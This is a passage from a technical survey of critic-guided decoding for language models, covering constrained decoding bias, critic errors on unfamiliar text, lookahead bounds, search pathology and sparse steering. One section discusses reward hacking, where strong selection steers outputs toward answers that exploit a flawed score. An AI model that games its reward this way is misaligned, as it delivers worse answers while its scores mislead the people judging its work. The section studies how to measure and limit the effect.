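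Grammar-constrained decoding is a common example of the first kind. When a language model must write valid code or data in a valid format, a parser blocks every token that would make a valid completion impossible. The next token is then sampled from the remaining ones, using the base model's rescaled probabilities. This is tilted sampling with a critic that scores a prefix 1 if it can still become valid and 0 otherwise. That critic is an exact V_max, but sampling from π* requires V_tilt, which here is the probability that the base model will complete the prefix validly. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) calls this probability expected future grammaticality.

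*The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives an example with five-letter binary strings. A string that starts with 1 can continue in any way, but one that starts with 0 must continue with 0s. There are 17 valid strings, and if the base model writes random bits, each should appear with probability 1/17. The parser allows both opening letters, so half of all outputs are 00000. The base model would complete an opening 0 correctly only 1 time in 16, so the parser's score overrates this opening by a factor of 16 relative to the other. The total variation distance between the actual and correct distributions is 0.44, although every output follows the rule. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) traces the problem to the lack of lookahead, since the rule doesn't account for how many valid strings follow each choice.

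Comparing methods doesn't require computing π*, which nobody can do directly for a full-sized model. If σ produces only valid text, its KL divergence from the base model equals its divergence from π* plus a constant, the negative logarithm of the probability that the base model produces valid text. *AdapTrack* (2025) uses this relation to rank constrained decoding methods by how much they distort a model's output.

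Such distortion matters when the base model supplies qualities that the score leaves out. Rohatgi and colleagues asked a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, for a one-sentence story without the letter "e". Without steering, it succeeded in only 6 of 10,000 attempts. When they blocked every token containing an "e", one story was about a character who wants to buy "two hamburgars". The rule allowed the start of "hamburgers" but then blocked the correct ending. The sentence passes the test, but the base model would almost never write it. Sampling from π* would have kept the base model's relative probabilities among valid sentences, and so favoured the ones that read naturally.

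Proportions also matter when someone uses many outputs together, for example as test inputs for a program or as training data. If nearly all the valid test cases contain short lists, they will miss bugs that appear only with long ones. Proportions matter too when someone draws many answers and keeps the best. If σ makes half of the good answers 85,000 times too rare, drawing more will hardly ever produce them.

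For a single maths problem with a checkable answer, only the score matters, so a sampler that always finds the same correct proof is as useful as one that finds every proof in its right proportion. The higher accuracy that Golowich and colleagues saw with sharper, less faithful scores fits this case. Even there, sampling may be a safer way to use a flawed critic than maximising its score. Rohatgi and colleagues cite experiments by Puri and co-authors that suggest this. They also construct a case where a method built to maximise the score gets a lower score than sampling, even though both use the exact V_tilt.

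## Text unlike the critic's training data

A critic usually learns from text that the base model wrote without steering. Once it steers, its choices determine which prefixes it scores next, and many of these were rare in its training data. Its scores are least reliable on these rare prefixes, so its next choice is more likely to be a mistake and may lead to even less familiar text. Zhou and colleagues point out that a critic that is accurate on the base model's text is not guaranteed to be accurate on the text it steers.

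The KL divergence from the base model shows how much the steered text differs from what that model usually writes. Zhou and colleagues steered the 8-billion-parameter model Llama 3.1 on competition maths problems. With a critic that estimates Q_β, the KL was 8.69, so a typical steered answer was about 6,000 times likelier under steering than under the base model. With a critic that estimates V_mean, the KL was 26.8 and the ratio was about 4 × 10^11. Accuracy rose from 43.9% without steering to 46.7% with the first critic and 45.3% with the second. Both critics improved accuracy even though the steered text was text the base model would rarely write, but the critic with the larger KL improved it less.

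Unfamiliar text doesn't always cause problems. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) steered three language-model agents through a grid environment, using value estimates trained only on valid actions. The rate of invalid actions rose from 0% to 0.17% for one agent and stayed at 0% for the other two. In an online-shopping task, the estimates improved the results even though they ranked only about 80% of action pairs correctly. The paper suggests that repeated ranking errors may offset some of the gains on longer tasks.

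### What imitation learning predicts

Imitation learning trains a model to copy an expert from recorded behaviour. Ordinary language-model training is an example, with existing text as the expert. The model trains on prefixes from that text but must continue its own prefixes when it generates, which creates a similar feedback loop.

Suppose a model makes a mistake with probability ε at each step of familiar text, and gets every later step wrong after its first mistake. Over T steps, it makes about εT²/2 mistakes on average when εT is small. With 1,000 tokens and an ε of 0.0001, the exact average is about 48 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if the model recovered immediately after each mistake.

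Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) used this reasoning in *Why Exposure Bias Matters* to place the total error of generated text between Tε and T²ε. They measured it for GPT-2, an early language model, using a fine-tuned copy as the expert. The error grew faster than the length of the text, at a rate they describe as near-quadratic. But it exceeded the no-accumulation level by only 39% for random sampling, 61% for always taking the most probable token and 70% for beam search, which keeps several drafts. Worst-case accumulation would have multiplied the error by several hundred over completions of up to 512 tokens. GPT-2 therefore recovered from most of its mistakes, or at least didn't make every later token wrong.

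Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, show that how errors accumulate depends on whether the model class can represent the expert. If it can, the bound on the distance between the model's and the expert's distributions over complete texts depends on the amount of data and the size of the class, but not on the length of the text. If it can't, next-token training may return a model whose squared distance from the expert is, up to a constant, H times that of the best model in the class, where H is the length of the text in tokens. Any training objective that sums a separate loss for each token has this weakness. Another estimator avoids it but is computationally impractical.

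These results don't apply directly to critics. The length-free guarantee holds because log-probabilities add up over tokens, so the training loss on expert text measures how well the model fits complete texts. A critic that steers towards π* has no samples from π* to learn from, and its squared error on base-model text doesn't add up to a distance between steered answers and π*.

The picking rule also favors tokens that the critic overrates. If a base model gives a bad token a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the critic overrates it by 0.5, tilted sampling at β = 0.1 picks it 13% of the time. Greedy steering picks it whenever it has the highest score.

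### Choosing the highest of many scores

Suppose that 50 siblings are equally good and that the critic's scores for them have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation s. On average, the critic overrates the highest-scoring sibling by about 2.25s, or about 3.24s if there are 1,000 siblings. The same bias inflates the targets in bootstrapped training, but during steering it affects which text the model writes.

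Steering repeats this selection at every step. If each prefix's error is independent of its parent's, the chosen prefix's score is always about 2.25s too high and the bias doesn't grow. But a network tends to repeat its errors, so suppose each prefix inherits its parent's error and adds an independent one, again with standard deviation s. In text chosen without the critic, the added errors partly cancel, and their total after 100 steps is typically about 10s. Greedy steering among 50 siblings picks the largest added error every time, which gives a total of about 225s. If s is 0.001, the critic overrates the steered text by about 0.225, but misjudges text chosen without it by only about 0.01. A rising score is therefore weak evidence that steering is working.

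None of this does harm when the siblings are equally good. If their true values vary, selection still finds better siblings than a random choice would, as long as the errors are independent of quality and typically the same size for all siblings. When the true values and the errors have the same spread, choosing the highest of 50 scores gains 1.6 standard deviations of true value, compared with 2.25 if there were no errors.

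Choosing the highest-scoring candidate becomes harmful when the critic's errors are larger on worse candidates. Suppose 49 familiar candidates have a true value of 0.5 and errors with a standard deviation of 0.01, while one unfamiliar candidate has a true value of 0.3 and an error with a standard deviation of 0.2. The best familiar score is about 0.52, and the unfamiliar candidate beats it about 13% of the time. Over 20 such choices, greedy steering has about a 94% chance of picking an unfamiliar candidate at least once.

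Tilted sampling selects less strongly. When s is well below β and the siblings have equal base-model probabilities, the critic overrates the sampled token by about s²/β on average. With s = 0.01 and β = 0.1, this is 0.1s.

### Reward models trained on complete answers

Some methods skip critic training and use an existing reward model, a network trained to predict which of two complete answers people prefer. ARGS, a method by Khanov and co-authors, applies such a model to every prefix and adds a multiple of its score to the next token's log-probability. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, object that training never determines these prefix scores. For a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, the usual training loss is

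−log σ( r(y_w) − r(y_l) ),

where σ is the logistic function. Only complete answers appear in it, so a reward model can minimise this loss while giving arbitrary scores to prefixes. In their example, every unfinished prefix gets a score of zero, and steering has no effect until the last token. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) makes the same point: requiring a scorer to match the reward model on complete answers doesn't settle how it should score partial ones.

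A real network trained on full answers will carry over some of what it learned to unfinished text, so its scores won't be arbitrary. *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared several scorers on summaries of Reddit posts, using each one to choose among blocks of text. The average reward was 3.2 without steering, 3.55 with ARGS, which uses a full-answer reward model, and 4.05 with a FUDGE-style critic trained on prefixes. The full-answer model achieved less than half of the critic's gain. The text it scores differs from its training data from the first token, before steering has produced anything unusual.

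Rashid and colleagues instead train the reward model on pairs of prefixes, where each prefix takes the label of its complete answer, as in FUDGE. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the difference between two prefix scores then gives the probability that the first prefix leads to the preferred answer. This probability describes the continuations in the preference dataset, which may come from a different model than the one being steered. The labels are also noisy, since all the earlier prefixes of an answer count as rejected even if it goes wrong only in its last line.

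Rashid and colleagues show that this method's token probabilities are proportional to a ratio of two target distributions, one for each prefix length. These targets are generally inconsistent with each other, so even with perfect training, the method doesn't sample from a single target distribution over complete answers. It still outperformed ARGS and Controlled Decoding in their experiments with two language models and three datasets.

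### An accurate critic for a flawed score

A critic that predicts the final score perfectly may still steer the model towards bad answers, because the score is only a stand-in for quality and steering favours answers that score better than they deserve. This problem, called over-optimisation or reward hacking, can happen even when answers are short, the critic makes no errors on prefixes, and its predictions are consistent.

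Best-of-n sampling isolates the problem. It draws n complete answers and keeps the one with the highest final score, so there is only one choice and nothing can compound. Suppose the true quality of an answer equals its percentile under the flawed score up to the 95th percentile, then falls in a straight line to zero at the 100th. The averages are:

| Answers drawn (n) | Percentile of the chosen answer | True quality |
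| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 6 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.34 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.02 |

The flawed score is right about 95% of answers, but strong selection picks almost entirely from the rest.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, prove that for best-of-n and similar methods, average true quality has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger. They call reward hacking inevitable, but the theorem also allows quality to rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then rise. It covers the exact target distribution π* too, with 1/β as the strength of selection. Writing r̂ for the flawed score and q for true quality, the slope is

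d E_π*[q] / d(1/β) = Cov_π*( q, r̂ ).

Stronger steering helps as long as the critic's scores correlate positively with quality among the answers the steered model currently writes. That correlation can turn negative while the correlation over the base model's answers is still strongly positive. *Whether or Where?* (2026) therefore studies how well score rank matches true utility within a fixed pool of candidates, particularly at the top of the ranking.

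In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues made a score wrong only for the top 5% of 60,000 answers to a prompt. With about 50 or more draws, a softer selection rule with a tuned strength got about 10% more true reward than best-of-n. They also trained small reward models on preferences from a larger one, whose scores they treated as the true reward. In some runs, true reward rose and then fell. In others, the small model disagreed with the larger one throughout, and the best choice was not to steer. Tuning the strength requires true scores for some answers, which Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting from a stronger but more expensive judge.

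Token-by-token steering can apply much stronger selection than best-of-n for the same amount of generated text. The KL divergence of best-of-n from the base model is at most log n − (n−1)/n. To reach the divergence of 8.69 that Zhou and colleagues measured, best-of-n would have to draw about 16,000 answers. Steering with a critic can therefore push a single answer past the point where a flawed score stops being useful.

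When the final score is reliable, as in maths problems with known answers, a decline under stronger selection suggests the critic is at fault. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that critic-guided search did better than repeated sampling when both produced few answers, but lost its advantage by 16 answers. Giving the critic more candidates to choose from did not help and sometimes made the results worse. In one comparison, performance fell by 19.3% on problems like those in training and by 25.8% on unfamiliar ones.

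### Limiting the critic's influence

The standard protection is a penalty, weighted by β, for departing from the base model. If final scores lie between 0 and 1, the target distribution makes any answer at most exp(1/β) times as likely as the base model does, regardless of the answer's length. This limit is not guaranteed when a learned critic does the steering, because its errors can shift the odds at every token.

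For pass-or-fail scores and β = 0.1, the exact target has a KL of at most 6.7 on any prompt. Zhou and colleagues used this β by default, and their better critic still averaged 8.69, which suggests that its errors moved the text further from the unsteered model than the exact target would have. When they lowered β on a set of school-level maths problems, the KL of the V_mean critic rose steeply, and accuracy eventually fell below that of the unsteered model. Developers therefore have reason to monitor the measured KL as well as setting β, though a low KL doesn't show that the remaining changes are good.

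In *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) use the critic only to block tokens that score below a threshold. The other tokens keep their relative probabilities from the base model. A value error of up to η changes which tokens are blocked only if some candidate's true value lies within η of the threshold. With exponential tilting, the same error can change the next-token distribution by a total variation distance of up to tanh(η/(2β)), which is 0.24 for an η of 0.05 and a β of 0.1. But the filter can be more sensitive to error than tilting if much of the probability is on tokens with values near the threshold.

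Einbinder and colleagues tested both rules by adding random noise to the critic's scores. The filter produced a higher share of harmless replies than Controlled Decoding in 14 of 15 comparisons. However, on one dataset the heaviest noise lowered the filter's share from 93.5% to 87.5%, while Controlled Decoding stayed at 79.5%. The tilt in Controlled Decoding was so weak that a score between 0 and 1 could change a token's odds by at most 22%, so the noise could have little effect. The noise also wasn't concentrated on unfamiliar text, so the test didn't cover the errors that steering selects for.

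Discounting uncertain scores reduces the effect of those errors. In the example with 49 familiar siblings, subtracting two standard deviations from every score lowers the chance of choosing the bad unfamiliar sibling from 13% to about 0.1%. But the rule would also reject an equally unfamiliar sibling with a true value of 0.7 about 84% of the time.

The discount also depends on a good estimate of the uncertainty. In *Uncertainty-Aware Search and Value Models*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) trained a critic with ten slightly different output layers, which tend to disagree more on unfamiliar text. They drew a random value for each candidate from the critic's range of estimates and kept the candidates with the highest draws, rather than subtracting a penalty. With 16 answers per problem, the share of school-level maths problems with at least one correct answer rose from 85.8% to 90.5%, about the same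 as the 90.8% from unsteered repeated sampling. But with one answer per problem, the share fell from 75.4% to 67.8%.

Adding the standard deviation to the score, rather than discounting for it, gave worse results than ignoring uncertainty. Yu and colleagues also report that uncertainty estimates helped little on harder competition problems, where the critic was poor. A critic's score for a prefix can be wrong even when its estimated uncertainty is low.

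### Retraining on steered text

A more direct remedy is to collect text from the steered model, label it and retrain the critic. The idea comes from DAgger, an imitation-learning algorithm that gathers training data in the situations the learner itself reaches.

Zhou and colleagues let the steered model write up to a random position and then let the base model finish. The prefixes come from steered text, but the final scores still measure the base model's continuations, so the critic's target doesn't change between rounds. A second round raised accuracy from 82.3% to 83.5% on school-level maths and from 67.4% to 68.5% on competition problems, and further rounds brought no major improvement.

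They also prove that, in the worst case, the total shortfall over K rounds grows with √K, so the average shortfall per round shrinks as 1/√K. The theorem assumes that the critic class contains the true distribution of final scores. It doesn't need a concentrability coefficient, because the critic trains on prefixes generated during steering. The bound is still very loose for text because it includes the vocabulary size as a factor and a term that can reach exp(1/β).

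Liu and colleagues let the steered model write the entire answer. In the first round, they sampled four answers per prompt from the base model, scored each with a reward model, and trained a 1-billion-parameter critic to predict that score from every prefix. In the second, they sampled new answers with tilted sampling at β = 0.5 (a multiplier of 2 in their notation) and trained again. When they used the critics to choose among blocks of text, the average rewards were:

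| Scorer | Summaries | Dialogue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ARGS | 3.55 | 2.1 |
| FUDGE-style critic | 4.05 | about 2.7 |
| Value Augmented Sampling, a bootstrapped critic | 4.15 | about 2.7 |
| Liu and colleagues, one round | 4.25 | 2.8 |
| Liu and colleagues, two rounds | 4.3 | 3.1 |

The second round raised the reward by 0.3 in dialogue but only 0.05 on summaries. A third round in dialogue raised it slightly, to 3.15. With tilted sampling on summaries, the other three methods lost reward once their token-level KL exceeded 0.4. The retrained critic reached a reward of about 3.5 at a KL of 0.8, where the others were below 3.2.

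Liu and colleagues attribute the gains to better coverage of the text that good steering produces. Their design also changes what the critic estimates, because the steered model now finishes the answers. In the earlier tree with two openings, the base model gets an average score of 0.05 after Right, but a model steered at β = 0.5 gets 0.28. Retraining on the steered model's answers would correctly move Right ahead of Left, which scores 0.1, even if the first critic had no errors. The reward comparisons don't separate the two effects. Doing so would require measuring the critic's error on steered text before and after retraining.

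Retraining the critic can't correct errors in the reward model that scores the finished text. Liu and colleagues used the same reward model to label the training data and to grade the results, so a higher reward could partly come from exploiting that model's errors. They also used GPT-4 to compare each method's dialogue replies with those of the unsteered model. GPT-4 chose the retrained critic's replies 77.5% of the time, compared with 68.5% for Value Augmented Sampling and 64.9% for the FUDGE-style critic. They estimated that training their critic took eight times as much computation as training either of the other two, and half as much as DPO, which retrains the language model itself.

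## Looking several tokens ahead and simulating continuations

Greedy steering scores a token as soon as it appears, when the text may give little sign of where it leads. With lookahead, a steering system writes out continuations of each candidate token and scores these longer texts before choosing. This gives the critic more text to judge, and near the end of an answer the continuations can reach the end, where the finished texts have true final scores.

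*Multiple-Step Greedy Policies in Online and Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Efroni, Dalal and colleagues, 2018) gives the standard definition of h-step lookahead. For text, this means considering every sequence of h tokens that could follow the current prefix, scoring the extended prefix each one produces, and taking the first token of the best sequence. With h = 1, this is greedy steering.

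### Choosing again at every token or keeping a whole block

In discounted problems, lookahead clearly improves the guarantee. If the critic is within ε of the best achievable value everywhere, the loss is at most

2γ^h ε/(1−γ),

a special case of a bound in Bhattacharya, Badyal and colleagues (2020), *Reinforcement Learning for POMDP*. The one-step bound has γ in place of γ^h. Looking further ahead applies the critic's score further in the future, where discounting shrinks its error. At γ = 0.99, the bound falls from 198ε for one step to 121ε for 50 steps and 73ε for 100.

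Text has no discount, so this benefit disappears. Suppose the critic is within ε of V_max at every unfinished prefix and finished answers get their true scores. At prefix s, let w be the continuation of h tokens that ends with the highest critic score. By the same argument as for a single token,

V_max(s, w) ≥ V_max(s) − 2ε.

The system keeps the first token of w and then looks ahead again. That token leaves at least V_max(s, w) achievable, so the choice loses at most 2ε, exactly as in greedy steering. The only saving comes at the end of the answer. Once h or fewer tokens remain, lookahead compares finished answers and loses nothing. The other H − h choices still depend on the critic, so the total loss is at most

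2ε(H − h).

If the system instead keeps all h tokens of w before choosing again, it makes only H/h choices. The last of these compares finished answers, so the total loss is at most

2ε(H/h − 1).

For 1,000 tokens and h = 50, the bound is 1,900ε when the method makes a new choice at every token and 38ε when it commits to whole blocks of 50 tokens. The bound for greedy steering is 1,998ε, so looking 50 tokens ahead at every step lowers it by only about 5%.

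One critic can reach both lookahead bounds. Take the earlier tree in which each b lowers the final score by 2ε, and let the critic's error depend on the token h − 1 places before the end of the prefix. If that token is b, the critic overrates the prefix by ε, and if it is a, the critic underrates it by ε. Prefixes shorter than h tokens get exact scores. When the system looks h tokens ahead, the token that controls the error is always the first new one. The two best plans are therefore

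b followed by h − 1 a's, with the score V_max(s) − 2ε + ε = V_max(s) − ε, and

h a's, with the score V_max(s) − ε.

If ties go to b, the system writes a b and discards the rest of the plan, which contains no more mistakes. At the next token it forms the same kind of plan and writes another b. With ε = 0.0005, H = 1,000 and h = 50, it writes 950 b's before its plans can reach the end of the answer, and it scores 0.05 instead of 1. A system that carries out each 50-token plan in full before planning again writes one b in each of the first 19 plans and scores 0.981.

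This critic has to match the lookahead depth exactly. If the system looked 49 tokens ahead, the token that controls the error would already be written, and if it looked 51 ahead, that token would be second in the plan. In both cases the system would write an a every time. Choosing again at every step can also do better than keeping whole blocks. With the original critic for this tree, whose error depends on the last token, a system that looks two or more tokens ahead and chooses again at every step loses nothing. Its plan may end in a b, but it replans before writing that b. If it kept whole blocks, it would have to write the b and could lose up to 2ε per block. Keeping whole blocks has the better worst case, but choosing again can correct a plan whose end the critic misjudged.

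*Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) proves a bound for lookahead that becomes 2γ^h ε/(1−γ^h) when the model of the environment is perfect and the search is exact. At γ = 0.99 and h = 50, that is 3.1ε, compared with 121ε from the classical bound. But it is easy to overlook that the proof assumes, for simplicity, that the agent carries out all h steps before it plans again.

Efroni, Ghavamzadeh and Mannor (2019), in *Online Planning with Lookahead Policies*, analyse a method that divides the horizon into blocks and, at each step, looks ahead only to the next block boundary. The agent makes a new choice at every step, but the point of comparison stays fixed within each block. In text, adding a token never has a random result, so each new choice continues the old plan (apart from ties) and the block bound still holds. The improvement comes from comparing critic scores at only a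 few fixed lengths.

Answers have no fixed length. *Occupation-Weighted Performance Bounds for Rollout Policies in Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (Hansson and Wahlberg, 2026) studies undiscounted processes that run until they reach an end state. For one-step choices, it replaces H with the expected number of steps under the policy in use, so a critic that favours long answers also creates more chances for error. The paper's sharper bound counts errors only at states one move away from those the policy visits. With h-step lookahead, errors up to h tokens away can matter too.

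Hansson and Wahlberg also have to show that the process ends, because a flawed value function can lead an agent to postpone the end forever. One of their sufficient conditions is that every step carries a penalty above some positive minimum. When text is scored only at the end, its steps carry no such penalty, so a critic that overrates unfinished answers could steer the model away from the end token until it reaches a length limit.

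### Comparing only some of the continuations

The bounds assume that the system examines every sequence of h tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 2.5 billion sequences of two tokens and 125 trillion of three. Efroni, Ghavamzadeh and Mannor give a search method whose computation grows with the number of distinct reachable states, which helps when many sequences of actions lead to the same state. In text, each sequence of tokens leads to a different state, so the method doesn't reduce the computation.

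Practical systems therefore examine only a sample of the possible continuations. Blockwise best-of-K, the block version of Controlled Decoding, draws K blocks of tokens from the base model and commits to the whole block it selects. Its loss also includes the gap between the best possible block and the best of the K sampled blocks.

Longer blocks reduce the number of choices that rely on the critic but make good blocks harder to find. In the task of writing 100 random letters without a c, a block of h letters has no c with probability (2/3)^h, which falls quickly as h grows. The table assumes that the critic always recognises a block with no c.

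| Letters per block | Choices before the last block | Letters drawn, on average, if sampling continues until each block is clean | Success rate with 16 candidates per block |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 99 | 150 | over 99.99% |
| 5 | 19 | 759 | 11% |
| 10 | 9 | 5,767 | less than one in a million |
| 20 | 4 | about 333,000 | practically zero |
| 100 | 0 | 4 × 10^19 | practically zero |

Mistakes do less harm in ordinary text because most prompts have many good continuations. But the same trade-off applies, and the bound 2ε(H/h − 1) covers only one side of it.

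Beam search delays the choice of each token instead of looking ahead a fixed number of tokens. It keeps W drafts of equal length, extends each by a token or a block, scores all extensions, and keeps the best W. The usual score is the draft's probability under the language model, but a critic's score can replace it. The system settles an early token only when all surviving drafts agree on it, which may be many tokens later.

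A beam of two drafts avoids nearly all the loss in the original tree, where the critic's error depends on the last token. The beam keeps both a and b when they tie at first. One token later, the error no longer depends on that choice, so continuations of b score 2ε lower than those of a and drop out. Only a b in the final position can still cause a loss, and using the true scores of the finished drafts prevents that too. Beam search helps much less when an error persists. If a critic overrates everything written after a certain opening, continuations of that opening can fill all W places in the beam before the critic's scores reveal that they are worse.

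Monte Carlo tree search gives promising branches more attention than others. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Don't throw away your value model!*, apply it to language models trained with PPO, a reinforcement-learning method that also produces a critic. To choose one token, their system, PPO-MCTS, runs many simulations, each starting from the current prefix. A simulation moves down the tree by repeatedly taking the token with the highest value of

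Q(s, z) + c · π(z | s) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, z)),

where Q is the value estimated so far for token z, π is the language model's probability, N(s) counts visits to the prefix and N(s, z) counts visits to z. The second term favours likely tokens that the search has rarely tried, and c sets its weight. When the simulation reaches a new prefix, it adds the most probable next tokens to the tree, scores the prefix with the critic, and updates the averages on the way back to the root. After all the simulations, the system chooses a token according to how often the search visited it.

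Averaging many scores reduces independent errors, but it doesn't remove an error that a whole branch shares. An offset shared by all sibling tokens would cancel in greedy steering, but it can determine which parts of the tree the search explores, because the standard algorithm starts untried tokens at a value of zero. Liu, Cohen and colleagues found that this could reduce the search to greedy decoding, because their critic's scores ran into the tens, so they started each new token at its parent's score instead.

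### When deeper search makes worse choices

Deeper search can lead to worse choices, even though the worst-case bounds never get worse as h grows. Researchers on game-playing programs discovered this around 1980. In a two-player game, a program usually scores positions some moves ahead and works backwards by minimax, taking the highest score where it moves and the lowest where its opponent moves. Nau (1980), in *Pathology on Game Trees*, identified an infinite class of game trees on which deeper search makes the program's choice more and more random, because all the moves become increasingly likely to get the same score. The problem disappears only when the search reaches the end of the game.

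Chess programs had meanwhile kept improving with deeper search. The artificial games probably behaved differently because they assigned wins and losses to final positions independently, so a position revealed little about its neighbours. In *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing*, Nau studied trees in which each final value is the sum of values along the path, which makes neighbouring outcomes similar, and found that the pathology disappeared. The scoring function also matters, since *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* (2013) removed the pathology from one of the artificial games by correcting a structural flaw in that function.

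Later work by Nau and others found that pathology is worst when each position offers many moves, when nearby positions have unrelated values, and when the scoring function can return only a few distinct values, as Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022) summarise in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*. In that later work, *When is it better not to look ahead?*, Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010) found situations where looking ahead did harm in two chess endgames, a version of the board game kalah, and the 8-puzzle, a one-player sliding-tile puzzle. Wilson, Parker and Nau add in *Error Minimizing Minimax* that even games where deeper search usually helps probably contain parts where it doesn't.

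Taking a maximum over noisy scores can cause the same problem in text, even though text has no opponent. Suppose Left has a V_max of 1 and Right has a V_max of 0.9, and the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. Greedy steering correctly chooses Left 76% of the time. Now suppose the system looks one token further, and each opening has 50 possible next tokens. After Left, one token has a value of 1 and the other 49 have a value of 0. After Right, all 50 tokens have a value of 0.9. The highest of the 50 noisy scores after Right is about 1.12 on average, while the one good token after Left scores 1 on average. The system now chooses Left only 13% of the time, although the critic is just as accurate as before.

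If all 50 tokens after Left had kept the value of 1, both maximums would have the same upward bias, and looking one token further would raise the success rate from 76% to about 94%. Deeper search therefore helps when neighbouring continuations have similar values and hurts when the better branch depends on a single continuation. Text probably contains both situations, because most word choices barely change the outcome but one wrong digit can make a calculation wrong.

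The one-player results don't agree on a remedy. In pathfinding, a heuristic estimates the remaining cost. It is "admissible" if it never overestimates that cost and "consistent" if it never falls by more than the cost of a move. For text, where tokens have no cost of their own, this means the critic never scores a prefix below V_max and its score never rises as tokens are added. This sense of "consistent" differs from that of a consistent critic, which has zero Bellman error. Bulitko, Li and colleagues (2003), in *Lookahead Pathologies for Single Agent Search*, showed that deeper search can do harm even when a heuristic meets both conditions. *Pathology in Single Agent Search* found that consistency was the most effective protection and that admissibility helped only in some cases. But *Thinking Too Much* cites an 8-puzzle experiment in which a pessimistic heuristic, the opposite of an admissible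 one, prevented the problem.

Monte Carlo tree search can fail in a similar way because it averages scores instead of taking a maximum. Nguyen and Ramanujan built artificial two-player games with an adjustable "critical rate", the chance that a move other than the designated best one turns a won position into a lost one. They ran the search on 500 games for each setting, with budgets from 10 to 100,000 simulations. At a critical rate of 1, more simulations led to worse choices in every setting they tried. At 0.9, this happened mostly when there were many moves and the search spread its simulations evenly, and at 0.5 it almost never happened.

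They also proved that the problem can occur with a perfect scoring function. If the search explores every branch equally, the average scores of good and bad moves converge. For 10,000 simulations, the proof requires an exploration constant of about 230,000, far above any sensible setting, but the same decline appeared in the experiments at much lower values. Nguyen and Ramanujan recommend measuring the quality of choices at several search budgets before relying on a larger one.

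### Steering only where the base model is uncertain

Another way to reduce the number of choices is to leave most tokens to the base model. This has a simple guarantee when the critic estimates V_mean. A token sampled from the base model has an average advantage of zero, because V_mean is already the average over such tokens. If the system steers greedily at N tokens on average and the critic is within ε everywhere, only those N choices can lose anything relative to the base model. The final score therefore averages at least

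V_mean(x) − 2εN.

Steering only 20% of the tokens in a 1,000-token answer reduces the maximum possible loss from 2,000ε to 400ε. It also gives up the gains at the other tokens, so the system needs to find the forks where candidates differ by more than the critic's error. In the earlier example, with ten forks worth 0.07 each and a critic accurate to within 0.01, steering only at those forks guarantees a gain of 0.5, as long as the forks occur regardless of what the other tokens are.

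A system can't observe the true differences between candidates, so *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* uses the base model's uncertainty as a substitute. Before each token, it computes the entropy of the next-token probabilities,

−Σ_z π_ref(z | s) · log π_ref(z | s),

and applies tilted sampling only if the entropy exceeds a threshold. The best threshold was usually about 1.0, slightly below the entropy of an even choice among three tokens (with natural logarithms). Where the base model is almost certain, the rule also keeps the critic from promoting a rare token that it overrates.

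In experiments with Qwen3 and Llama models on harmful requests, general instructions and factual questions, nearly every model did best with between 20% and 80% of its tokens steered. Steering more tokens didn't help and sometimes lowered the measured quality. Choosing tokens by entropy worked better than choosing the same number at random, so steering fewer tokens is not enough by itself. Steering only the opening tokens worked fairly well for safety but poorly for helpfulness.

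These results fit the idea that the critic adds more error than information at many tokens, but they don't prove it, because steering fewer tokens also keeps the text closer to the base model, which could improve quality by itself. The critic was also unusual in that its training required only the average of its scores along an answer to match the final reward, so a single score need not estimate the value of its prefix. The best share of tokens to steer may therefore differ for other critics. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* also acknowledges that entropy can miss important tokens, because a model may be confident about a consequential choice.

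Occasional steering is riskier when each choice comes from looking several steps ahead. Efroni, Dalal and colleagues prove that, with exact values, mixing any amount of one-step greedy choice into a policy never makes it worse. With lookahead of two or more steps, this is guaranteed only if the agent always follows the lookahead policy. Their example is a tightrope walker whose old policy stays off the rope and would fall if placed on it. Lookahead correctly recommends stepping onto the rope and walking to the other side. A walker who follows that advice only occasionally will sometimes step on, revert to the old policy halfway, and fall. Similarly, a steered model might start an ambitious proof that the base model can't finish.

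### Rollouts instead of critic scores

A system can avoid the critic's errors on partial text by letting the base model finish the answer from each candidate token and averaging the final scores. These rollouts estimate V_mean without bias. If the averages are exact and the system uses them to choose every token, a classical result guarantees that steering does at least as well as the base model. But V_mean is the wrong quantity for finding the best answer, as in the tree where it is higher for Left.

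Their errors come from sampling. If a candidate's success rate is p, the average of n pass-or-fail rollouts has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n). Near p = 0.5, the difference between two candidates has a standard error of √(0.5/n). For a true difference of 0.02 to equal two standard errors,

2 · √(0.5/n) = 0.02, so n = 5,000 rollouts for each candidate.

Halfway through a 1,000-token answer, each rollout adds about 500 tokens, so the 10,000 rollouts needed for one choice between two candidates take about 5 million tokens. Making such a choice at every position would take about 5 billion. *ProAct* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 4-billion-parameter model needs 3 to 6 seconds to reason through and choose one move in a game. At that speed, generating just one move for each of 10,000 rollouts, one after another, would take 8 to 17 hours. Rollouts therefore can't separate such closely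 matched candidates at every token.

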